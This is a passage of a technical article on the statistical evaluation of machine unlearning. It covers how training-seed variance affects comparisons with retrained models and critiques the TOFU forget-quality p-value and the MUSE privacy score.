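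An evaluator who compares M methods can start all of them from the same originals, so the methods share the compute used for training. The best number of unlearning runs per original, J, then falls by a factor of about √M. With four methods like UNSIR, J would be below 1, so one run per original is enough. Sharing the originals also makes the comparison fairer, since an unusual original affects every method.

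A pilot with at least two unlearning runs per original model (J ≥ 2) can provide estimates of the two variances in the formula. The variance among runs from the same original, averaged over the originals, estimates σ²_unlearn. The variance of the originals' averages, minus σ²_unlearn/J, estimates σ²_train. With only one run per original, the two variances cannot be separated. The ten-seed experiments in *SUPREME* have this limitation, although the software lets users set a separate seed for each stage.

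### What 75 training seeds showed

Lanyon and colleagues trained 18-layer networks from scratch on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small photographs, and on CIFAR-20, which groups the same photographs into 20 broad classes. They used 75 training seeds and ran each unlearning method ten times on every original model. In each experiment they removed either a whole class or a subclass, which is one of the narrower classes inside a CIFAR-20 class. They tried five forget classes in each setting and measured forget accuracy on test images of the forgotten class.

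The table gives standard deviations of forget accuracy in percentage points, calculated as the square roots of the reported average variances. SSD shrinks weights that matter much more to the forget set than to the retain set, and LFSSD is a variant of it.

| Method | Whole class: between originals | Whole class: between unlearning runs | Subclass: between originals | Subclass: between unlearning runs |
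|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSD, original code | 0.3 | 0.2 | 2.5 | 0.8 |
| SSD, corrected code | 21.3 | 0 | 17.2 | 0 |
| LFSSD, original code | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| LFSSD, corrected code | 0 | 0 | 6.6 | 0 |
| Bad Teacher | 1.5 | 1.3 | 2.8 | 3.5 |
| UNSIR | 6.2 | 4.8 | 5.7 | 5.3 |
| Random Labels | 0 | 0 | 2.7 | 6.6 |

The corrected SSD is deterministic, so repeated runs on one original model would have shown no variation, but its forget accuracy varied by about 21 points between originals. That figure comes from an average variance of 455 across forget classes. The variances for individual classes had a standard deviation of 529, so some classes must have varied far less than others.

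Random Labels, which teaches the model wrong labels for the forgotten class, is the clearest exception to the rule that originals matter most. When it removed a subclass, the unlearning seed caused more than four-fifths of the variance. The best plan in that case is about five unlearning runs per original, but using only one original would still leave an error of at least 2.7 points, so more than one is necessary.

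To get a 95% confidence interval of total width W for the average, an evaluator needs about

I = (3.92/W)² × (σ²_train + σ²_unlearn/J)

originals. For a width of two points in the whole-class experiments, this averages 12 originals for Bad Teacher, 184 for UNSIR and 1,749 for the corrected SSD. Nobody should train 1,749 models to find SSD's average to within a point. A user gets one unlearned model, and a spread of 21 points is reason enough not to rely on the method with those settings. The formula also gives one original for Random Labels, but only because 75 originals had already shown that its results don't vary. An evaluator who begins with one original can't know this.

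### An error in the code and the randomness left on

SSD measures a weight's importance by squaring each example's gradient and averaging the squares. Lanyon and colleagues found that the original code averaged the gradients over a batch before squaring. If two examples in a batch had gradients of 3 and −3, the correct importance would be 9, but the original code would give 0. The error also made the result depend on how the code shuffled examples into batches, so a method that should have been deterministic gave different results with different unlearning seeds.

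The correction removed that variation, but it also changed which weights the method shrinks. The researchers kept the old settings and say that the corrected version still needs tuning, so the 21-point spread may be much larger than it would be for a well-tuned SSD. They write that their versions are more stable across training seeds. This is true of retain accuracy, where the standard deviation between originals in the whole-class experiments fell from 11.0 to 9.6 points for SSD and from 3.3 to 0.2 points for LFSSD, but SSD's forget accuracy became less stable.

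They also left hardware nondeterminism on during training. The derivation assumes that the two seeds determine each result, but repeating a training run with the same seed would probably give a different original. σ²_train therefore includes hardware differences between originals. This does little harm to the estimates, because developers usually train under the same conditions, and Summers and Dinneen found that adding one more source of randomness hardly widens the spread after long training. σ²_unlearn likewise includes rounding differences during unlearning. The corrected SSD's accuracy had zero variance between runs, so these differences were evidently too small to change it.

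The same problem appeared in a search-ranking task where ten simulated users trained a shared model. Lanyon and colleagues ran unlearning ten times from one original model, then once from each of ten original models. The results varied much more across the ten original models. A small language-model test also showed large differences between training seeds.

### When retrained models vary less

In the image experiments, forget and retain accuracy usually varied less between retrained models than between unlearned ones. This is probably because ordinary training continues until accuracy settles, while many unlearning methods stop while it is still changing rapidly, so a small difference between two original models can become a large one after unlearning. The experiments don't test this explanation.

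The tasks also make this result more likely, because the noise floor for forget accuracy is about zero when the forget set is a whole class. Forget accuracy can vary somewhat with subclasses, because a retrained model can still put the forgotten images in the right broad class, and it can vary more with random forget sets. On the 18 random face photos in *SUPREME*, forget accuracy varied about as much between retrained transformers (a standard deviation of 5.7 points) as the gap between fine-tuned and retrained models did (5.4 points).

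The relative sizes matter for dividing the budget. If there are K retrained models, the difference between the average unlearned and average retrained result has variance

(1/I) × (σ²_train + σ²_unlearn/J) + σ²_retrain/K

Suppose the standard deviation between retrained models is half that between the originals' averages, and an original with its unlearning runs costs about as much as a retrained model. For a fixed budget, the variance is then smallest with twice as many originals as retrained models. This applies only to comparing averages. An evaluator who wants to know whether one unlearned model could plausibly be a retrained one needs enough retrained models to show their range, even if that range is narrow.

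### Ten seeds and eighteen methods

*Deep Unlearn* (Cadet, Borovykh and colleagues, 2024) is the largest benchmark with several training seeds. It covers 18 unlearning methods on nine combinations of dataset and network. For each combination, the researchers trained ten original models and ten retrained models from the same ten initialization seeds, then unlearned each original once with the chosen settings. The forget set was one fixed random tenth of the training data.

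This design could have shown how much retrained models vary on a random forget set, but the results tables contain only averages over the ten seeds. The main score is the sum of a method's relative deviations from retraining in accuracy on the retain, forget and test sets. On CIFAR-10, four methods score 0.07, two score 0.08 and plain fine-tuning scores 0.09. Without a measure of the variation between retrained models, a reader can't tell whether a second group of them would also have scored 0.07.

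Cadet and colleagues rely less on such small differences by sorting methods with similar scores into three groups, then counting how often each method is in the best group. They put a method in a separate "failed" group unless it produces a usable model from all ten originals. A method that adds noise to weights according to their estimated importance failed in all nine combinations, and one based on influence functions (estimates of how removing an example changes the weights) failed in six. Testing on one original could have missed some of those failures, and averaging only the successful runs would have hidden them.

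The ten retrained models also revealed a weakness in a simple membership inference attack. On CIFAR-100, the attack labeled about 60% to 65% of forgotten images as forgotten in at least five of ten retrained models. This is no better than chance, because a fair coin gives at least five heads in ten tosses 62% of the time. But the attack labeled 10% of the images as forgotten in all ten retrained 18-layer networks, compared with the 0.1% that independent coin tosses would give. None of these models had trained on the images, so the attack's labels probably depended on something stable about the images, such as being unusually easy or hard to classify. More retrained models won't remove this bias, so the evaluator needs to compare how often the attack succeeds on each image after unlearning and after retraining.

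Most of the unlearning runs went into choosing hyperparameters. Cadet and colleagues tried 300 settings for each method in each combination and then made ten final runs. Masked Small Gradients, their best method overall, runs about 5.3 times as fast as retraining on average. At that speed, 300 trials take about as long as retraining 57 models. A researcher with enough compute to run such a search for 18 methods also has enough to train more than ten reference models, which all the methods share.

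### Reusing trained models

Triantafillou and colleagues tested how much computing they could save on their forgetting score, which compares 1,024 unlearned with 1,024 retrained models. To get error bars, they calculated the score 20 times. In the most expensive design, every calculation uses newly trained models. Three cheaper designs reuse some of the work:

| Design | Originals | Retrained models | Unlearning runs per method |
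|---|---|---|---|
| All fresh | 20,480 | 20,480 | 20,480 |
| Bootstrapping | 8,192 | 8,192 | 8,192 |
| Reused sets | 1,024 | 1,024 | 20,480 |
| One original | 1 | 1,024 | 20,480 |

Bootstrapping starts with a pool of 8,192 original models, their unlearned versions and 8,192 retrained models. Each calculation draws 1,024 of each at random, with replacement. Larger pools gave results closer to those from all fresh models, but drawing more often from the same pool did not help. With reused sets, every calculation uses the same original and retrained models, and only the unlearning seeds change.

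Both designs gave similar scores to the all-fresh design and ranked the methods in the same order. Reused sets need only a twentieth of the training runs, so they are the obvious choice for a ranking. Their error bars are less trustworthy, because all 20 scores use the same trained models and differ only in their unlearning seeds. For a deterministic method, the 20 scores would be identical. An evaluator can get better error bars by also resampling the trained models, keeping each unlearned model paired with the trained model it came from.

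The design with one original underrated an entry called Fanchuan. Triantafillou and colleagues suggest this is because Fanchuan is the most deterministic of the methods they compared and adds no noise of its own. The variance formula shows why determinism matters. Suppose a method reproduces the reference distribution perfectly and gets 15/16 of its variance from the choice of original. When all runs start from one original, only 1/16 of the variance remains, so the standard deviation is a quarter of what it should be. An attacker can then recognize the unlearned models by how tightly they cluster. If the results are normally distributed, the strongest attack on 1,024 models of each kind gives an ε of about 6 even when the average matches the reference exactly. Usually the average will differ too, because it depends on a single original. Methods that add a lot of noise lose a smaller share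 of their variance, so they look better by comparison.

The 2023 competition used one original model, with 512 unlearning runs and 512 retrained models, because every submission had to finish its 512 runs within eight hours, or about 56 seconds per run. Fanchuan won under these conditions. The competition report's main comparisons use a different original model for every unlearned model. Lanyon and colleagues describe the report's experiments as using single training seeds, which is true only of the competition and of the design that needs the least compute.

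### How precisely a few retrained models measure the noise floor

The noise floor is itself an estimate. If K retrained models have normally distributed results, the relative error of their standard deviation s is approximately

1/√(2(K − 1))

Halving this error takes about four times as many models. The last column shows how large the true standard deviation could be if the measured one were exactly one point.

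| Retrained models | Relative error of s | 95% interval for the true value |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 0.5 to 6.3 points |
| 5 | 35% | 0.6 to 2.9 points |
| 10 | 24% | 0.7 to 1.8 points |
| 20 | 16% | 0.8 to 1.5 points |
| 50 | 10% | 0.8 to 1.2 points |

With three models, we can conclude little more than that the true value is probably not tiny. Rare failed runs make all of these figures too optimistic.

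Comparing two measured spreads is even less reliable. Tang and colleagues report, from three seeds, that the standard deviations of their *Unmerge* variants are 1.7 to 4.5 times smaller than those of two rival methods. If two methods were equally variable, their three-run standard deviations would differ by a factor of 1.7 or more about half of the time, and by 4.5 or more about 9% of the time. Three seeds can't establish that one method is more stable than another unless the difference is very large.

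Resampling shows this uncertainty but doesn't reduce it. Yong and colleagues drew 10,000 random samples from their ten retrained models, with repeats allowed, and rebuilt the normal range from each sample. They reported a difference only if an unlearned model fell outside the range in at least 95% of the samples. But each sample contained only six or seven different models on average, and resampling can't reveal a kind of retrained model missing from the original ten.

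### Three budgets

Triantafillou and colleagues point out that approximate unlearning loses its purpose if testing it takes more computing than retraining. A developer with a single deletion request and enough money for 60 retrained models should retrain once. The plans below make sense for someone who wants to use a method many times or publish a claim about it. Even then, the results have to carry over to new forget sets, so the test should include the kinds of requests the developer expects.

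The training times are based on 1,000 seconds per model on one GPU, close to the average Lanyon and colleagues measured for their image networks. They exclude unlearning, evaluation and tuning. Each plan covers one forget set.

| Budget | Originals | Retrained models | Unlearning runs per method | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 5 | 5 | 10 | 3 hours |
| Medium | 20 | 40 | 30 | 17 hours |
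| Large | 100 | 200 | 100 | 3.5 days |

With a small budget, the evaluator runs each method twice on each original model. The second run takes little compute and shows whether the unlearning seed has a large effect. The evaluator should also score the five retrained models against each other, using the same metric as for the unlearned models. *AI Engram* (2026) does this with five seeds, so retraining gets a tug-of-war score below 1. The paper calls this score a realistic upper bound, although a method whose results always lie near the retraining average could exceed it. Five models of each kind are enough to reject a method that misses by many times the noise floor, but not to confirm that a good method matches retraining or to rank two good methods. The evaluator should therefore publish all the individual results and draw no conclusions from close comparisons.

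With a medium budget, 39 of the 40 retrained models serve as references and the other is a control. Thirty-nine references are just enough for the two-sided rank test, and they give the standard deviation to within about 11%. The evaluator runs each method three times on five of the originals and once on the other 15. The repeated runs give a rough estimate of σ²_unlearn and show whether to spend more money on unlearning runs or on originals. With 20 originals, the evaluator also has an 88% chance of seeing a failure that affects one original in ten.

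The large budget is for comparing distributions example by example. The evaluator uses one group of 100 retrained models as the reference for 100 unlearned models, each made from a different original model, and a second group of retrained models to measure the noise floor. More than one unlearning run per original would add little here, because runs that share an original are not independent draws. The evaluator should reserve part of the budget for training new models to retest the examples with the highest scores.

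All forget sets can share the same originals, but each needs its own retrained models. In *SUPREME*, removing five identities one at a time with ten seeds took ten originals and 50 retrained models per network. Five forget sets under the medium plan would take 20 originals and 200 retrained models. A developer can train fewer models by using the full plan for one forget set and about five retrained models for each of the others. The results in *RULER* varied most between the smallest forget sets, so a developer who expects requests to delete a handful of records should test more forget sets of that size before adding seeds to any one of them.

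## Language-model benchmarks that compare with one retain model

Pretraining a large language model dozens of times to test an unlearning method is impractical. Benchmark designers instead briefly fine-tune a pretrained model on the forget set, then test whether unlearning methods can remove what the fine-tuning added. A retain model is a model fine-tuned without the forget set, and most benchmarks train only one.

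### TOFU and its forget quality score

For *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 invent 200 authors and write 20 questions and answers about each. Because the authors don't exist, a model can't have learned anything about them in pretraining. The original model trains on all 4,000 questions for five epochs. The forget set covers 2, 10 or 20 authors (1%, 5% or 10% of the questions). The retain model starts from the same pretrained checkpoint and trains on the remaining authors.

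For each question, GPT-4 also wrote a paraphrase of the right answer and five wrong answers in the same style. The evaluator computes a truth ratio:

truth ratio = average over wrong answers of P(wrong answer)^(1/length) / P(paraphrased right answer)^(1/length)

The exponents keep long answers from looking unlikely merely because they are long. The ratio is low for a model that has learned about the author, because it assigns the right answer a higher probability than the wrong ones, and higher for a model that hasn't.

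The evaluator computes the ratio for every forgotten question with both the unlearned model and the retain model, then compares the two lists of ratios with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. The test statistic D is the largest difference, at any cutoff, between the shares of the two lists that fall below that cutoff. Forget quality is the test's p-value, so a high value is meant to indicate good forgetting.

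In an invented example with five forgotten questions, the retain model's ratios are 0.6, 0.8, 0.9, 1.1 and 1.3, and the unlearned model's are 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 0.85 and 1.2. Three of the unlearned model's ratios are below 0.75, compared with one of the retain model's, so the gap at that cutoff is 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4. No other cutoff gives a larger gap, so D is 0.4 and the p-value is 0.87, which looks like excellent forgetting. The same gap on 40 questions would give a p-value of 0.003.

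When the p-value is small, it is approximately

p ≈ 2 · exp(−nD²)

where n is the number of forgotten questions, as *Temper-Then-Tilt* (2026) writes it. Forget quality therefore depends on the size of the forget set as well as on how far the unlearned model is from the retain model.

| Forgotten questions | Largest D with a p-value above 0.05 | p-value when D is 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.300 | 0.99 |
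| 200 | 0.135 | 0.27 |
| 400 | 0.095 | 0.04 |

### What the test treats as random

The test treats the questions as a random sample and the two models as fixed. It checks whether the choice of questions alone could explain a difference this large between the two lists, and doesn't measure how much a second retain model would differ from the first.

With many questions, the test can therefore reject a genuine retain model. In an invented example, the logarithm of the truth ratio is normally distributed across questions, and a second retain model's values are all a quarter of a standard deviation higher because of its training seed. D is about 0.10. The second retain model passes with 40 or 200 questions but fails with 400, and adding more questions makes rejection more certain.

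With few questions, a poor method can pass. On the 1% split, which has 40 questions, the share of low truth ratios can differ by 30 percentage points without a significant result. Maini and colleagues compared their retain models with the pretrained model, which had never seen any of the authors, and got p-values of 0.165 on the 1% split, 0.030 on the 5% split and 0.003 on the 10% split. The last two are below the usual threshold of 0.05, although the paper says the test can't distinguish the pretrained model from the retain models on forget data. The pretrained model passes only on the 1% split, where the gap is largest, with a D of 0.25 compared with roughly 0.13 to 0.15 on the other two splits.

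The formula also assumes that the two lists come from separate samples of questions, but both models answer the same ones. A hard question tends to be hard for both models, so two retain models' lists will usually be more similar than lists from separate samples would be, and the p-value will be too high. The questions aren't independent of each other either. The 1% split covers only two authors, so its 40 questions contain much less information than questions about 40 different authors would.

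Because the test compares sorted lists, its result doesn't depend on which question produced which ratio. If a retain model had a ratio of 0.5 on every question about one author and 1.5 on every question about another, an unlearned model with the two authors' ratios swapped would get a p-value of 1, the best possible score.

### How researchers use the p-value

*DP2Unlearning* (2025) treats a p-value of at least 0.05 as good forgetting. It justifies this threshold partly by its dataset of 4,000 instances, but the test's sensitivity depends on the number of forgotten questions. With only 40 questions, a p-value above 0.05 is weak evidence that the unlearned model matches the retain model.

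Other papers give the score less weight or replace it. *Revisiting the Past* (2025) calls it "highly sensitive" and reports it only in an appendix because it was often too low for a clear comparison. *CLEAR* (2024), a benchmark that also uses images, found that the p-value sometimes failed to reflect differences in the data and replaced it with the Jensen–Shannon distance, which measures how far apart two distributions are.

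The p-value can also improve without any visible forgetting. Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, used gradient ascent to unlearn the 1% split from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The logarithm of the p-value rose from −20.73 to −5.03, yet the model still reproduced forgotten answers word for word. When they scored the original answers instead of the paraphrases, the logarithm was −31.05. (They describe these as base-10 logarithms, but a test on 40 questions can't go below −22.7 on that scale, so they may be natural logarithms.)

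A model that outputs gibberish may assign equally low probabilities to right and wrong answers. Maini and colleagues acknowledge that such a model can score well on forget quality, and they use a separate utility score to detect it.

### Retain models compared with each other

Maini and colleagues chose the truth ratio over plain probability partly because two retain models trained with different seeds might give the same answer different probabilities. Dividing one probability by another removes differences in overall confidence, but not differences in which answer a model prefers.

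They did compare retain models with each other, but no pair differed only in its seed. The three models, based on Llama-2-7B, had trained on 90%, 95% and 99% of the data. On questions that neither model in a pair had seen, the p-values were 0.87, 0.77 and 0.99. It is reassuring that all three pairs passed easily even though the models differed in their training data as well as their training randomness. But a correctly calibrated test would give a p-value of 0.77 or higher only about a quarter of the time, so these results also fit the suspicion that the test is too lenient when both models answer the same questions. The pair with 200 shared questions had a D of 0.06. If D stayed the same with more questions, a test with about 1,100 questions would reject one of these retain models.

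Cho and colleagues trained TOFU retain models with three different seeds. Their metric, FADE, draws 100 answers to each question from each of two models and measures how much less probability the other model assigns to them. It adds the KL divergences in both directions. They used the distance between retain models as a baseline, and all five unlearning methods they tested produced models much further than that from the retain model. With two methods based on gradient ascent, the model moved further from the retain model as unlearning continued.

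The three retain models still assigned different probabilities to individual answers. The table shows each model's negative log-probability for three answers to a question about the profession of a forgotten author's father. Each extra unit means an answer is about 2.7 times less likely. The last column shows results for a model unlearned with direct preference optimization (DPO), which here trains it to favor refusals over the forgotten answers.

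| Answer | Retain A | Retain B | Retain C | Unlearned (DPO) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A professional videographer | 1.2 | 2.8 | 6.4 | 14.4 |
| A respected dermatologist in Taipei | 1.9 | 0.9 | 1.7 | 20.6 |
| A dietitian | 3.4 | 7.2 | 10.6 | 16.1 |

Model A assigns the videographer answer about twice the probability of the dermatologist answer, while model C assigns the dermatologist answer about 110 times the probability of the videographer answer. For "a dietitian", C's probability is closer to the unlearned model's than to A's. Selection explains part of these differences, because the researchers listed the answers that were most likely under A. But an evaluator with only one retain model and a few answers could easily mistake ordinary variation for a trace of unlearning, or the reverse.

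An experiment on image generators in the same paper had a much clearer result. Two retain models trained without a painter's style were 0.27 to 1.92 apart, depending on the painter. The original models were 84 to 108 away from the retain model, and the unlearned models were 149 to 342 away. With differences this large, one retain model is enough to reject every method.

### The MUSE privacy score

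Shi, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *MUSE*, test unlearning on BBC news articles and on the Harry Potter books, using models with 7 billion parameters. Their privacy score is based on a membership inference attack that looks at the least likely words in a passage, since models rarely find any word very surprising in text they have trained on. The attack's AUC is the chance that a random forgotten passage looks less familiar to the model than a random unseen one. It is about 0.5 if the model treats both kinds alike, and it was almost zero for the original news model. The score is

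PrivLeak = 100 × (AUC of unlearned model − AUC of retain model) / AUC of retain model

A method passes if its score is between −5 and 5. On the news articles, the single retain model had an AUC of 0.47, so an unlearned model passes if its AUC is between about 0.447 and 0.493. If the attack did no better than guessing, with an AUC of 0.5, the method would score 6.4 and fail for forgetting too much.

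Gradient ascent scored 5.2 on the news articles and narrowly failed. It would have passed if the retain model's AUC had been just 0.001 higher. (The method had destroyed the model's usefulness anyway, so nobody would have deployed it.)

To judge whether the 5% band suits this metric, we would need to measure how much the AUC varies between retain models. If the AUCs are normally distributed, their standard deviation must be at most 0.0085 for 95% of genuine retain models to pass. With a hypothetical standard deviation of 0.02, about 41% would fail. Shi and colleagues give no confidence intervals for PrivLeak. They give them for their other scores by resampling the examples, but this method wouldn't capture training randomness.

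The retain model also affects how long unlearning runs. Shi and colleagues stop most methods at the first epoch where the unlearned model answers questions about retained data worse than the retain model does. On the news articles, the original model scored 55.2 on these questions and the retain model 55.0. If a different seed had produced a retain model that scored 55.3, the original model would have met the stopping condition before unlearning began.

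Researchers still use the score this way in 2026. *GROM* (2026) reports −3.80 on the news articles and −0.22 on the books, and describes both as close to the retraining value of 0. Both scores are inside the band, but without a noise floor a reader can't tell whether −0.22 is meaningfully better than −3.80.

A score based on closeness to one retain model can determine a whole ranking. *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) presents a shared software framework for TOFU, MUSE and a third benchmark. For TOFU, it combines scores for forgetting, usefulness and privacy. The privacy score measures how close a model is to one retain model on four membership inference attacks, so the retain model itself scores 1.00.

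When the score includes privacy, SimNPO comes first of eight methods with 0.53, ahead of RMU with 0.52. GradDiff, which combines gradient ascent with ordinary training on retained data, comes last. Without privacy, GradDiff comes first and SimNPO sixth. The top two scores are also so close that RMU would come first if SimNPO's privacy score were 0.60 instead of 0.63.

### Five training seeds on the smallest TOFU split

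Lanyon and colleagues used this framework to test how much forget quality depends on the original model. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on TOFU with five training seeds, then ran each unlearning method once on each of the five resulting models, with the 1% split as the forget set. For some methods, including gradient ascent, the five results covered nearly the full range of forget quality, so a researcher with only one original model could have reported almost any value. The unlearned models' usefulness also varied widely.

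The experiment covers only one model and one split, with five originals per method and four retain models as a baseline. Each original was unlearned only once, so the spread combines randomness from training and unlearning. The p-value also exaggerates the spread. On 40 questions, a D of 0.10 gives a p-value of 0.99 and a D of 0.35 gives 0.01, so changing the gap by the equivalent of ten questions moves the p-value across almost its whole range. The results show that forget quality from one original is unreliable on this split, but they don't show that the models' behavior varied as much as the score did.

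The experiment would be easy to repeat on a larger scale, because each training run took about ten minutes. At that rate, training 500 retain models for TOFU would take about three and a half days on one GPU. Maini and colleagues had ruled out a comparison with hundreds of trained models as infeasible for language models, which is true of pretraining but not of these short runs.

### Seed checks in recent work

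Recent papers repeat some runs, but rarely the training of the retain model used as the reference. *Enhanced Masked Diffusion Unlearning* (2026) repeats its TOFU experiment with three unlearning seeds and reports a standard deviation of 0.005 for one model's overlap with the forgotten answers. It concludes that the result doesn't depend on any single training draw. But repeating only the unlearning can't show how much the result would change with a different original model or retain model.

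*Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026) uses three training seeds to test whether an added training term improves SimNPO. The gain in overall score was 0.100, with a standard deviation of 0.003. Comparing the two versions seed by seed is a good way to show which is better, but it doesn't show how close either is to a retrained model.

*Graph-Guided Selective Unlearning for Language Models* (2026) uses only one training seed. It computes confidence intervals by resampling its test questions and states that these intervals do not measure variation across seeds.

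Dorna and colleagues came close to providing a reference distribution. To test their metrics, they trained 30 models that had never seen the forgotten facts. They varied the training data, learning rate and number of epochs, but did not deliberately vary the seed. Only ten of the models were trained on the retain set alone, and those came from five runs, each saved after 5 and 10 epochs. The pool is useful for checking whether a metric can detect knowledge at all, but its spread is probably too wide to serve as a noise floor, because most of the models follow a different recipe from the original.

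### Changes that cost little

Benchmark maintainers could help most by training and publishing more retain models. Training 19 for each of the three TOFU splits, plus 20 original models shared between the splits, would take about 13 hours at ten minutes per run. Dorna and colleagues have already released more than 450 checkpoints, so distributing another 77 is realistic. Anyone testing a new method could then download the reference distribution.

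Fine-tuning several retain models for MUSE would take more computing but is still feasible. One retain model for the news articles should take about 17 minutes on the eight GPUs that Shi and colleagues used, and ten should take about three hours, excluding evaluation. This estimate is based on MUSE's timings for gradient ascent, which takes the same amount of computing per step as ordinary training.

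With 19 retain models, an evaluator can replace the forget quality p-value with the pooled rank test, using D as the distance between models. A genuine retain model then fails at most 5% of the time, whether there are 40 questions or 400. Adding questions makes bad methods easier to catch without making good ones more likely to fail. The evaluator should also publish D, so that readers can compare it with the D between retain models.

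For MUSE, the evaluator can publish the AUC of every retain model and set the tolerance from the spread of those values. The stopping rule should use the average of several retain models that are not used for scoring.

The two authors in the smallest TOFU split are also too few. An evaluator could repeat the test with several different pairs of authors, each with its own retain models, and report the results for each author separately. This would show whether a method works for most authors or only for the two in the published split. Five pairs with five retain models each would take about four hours.
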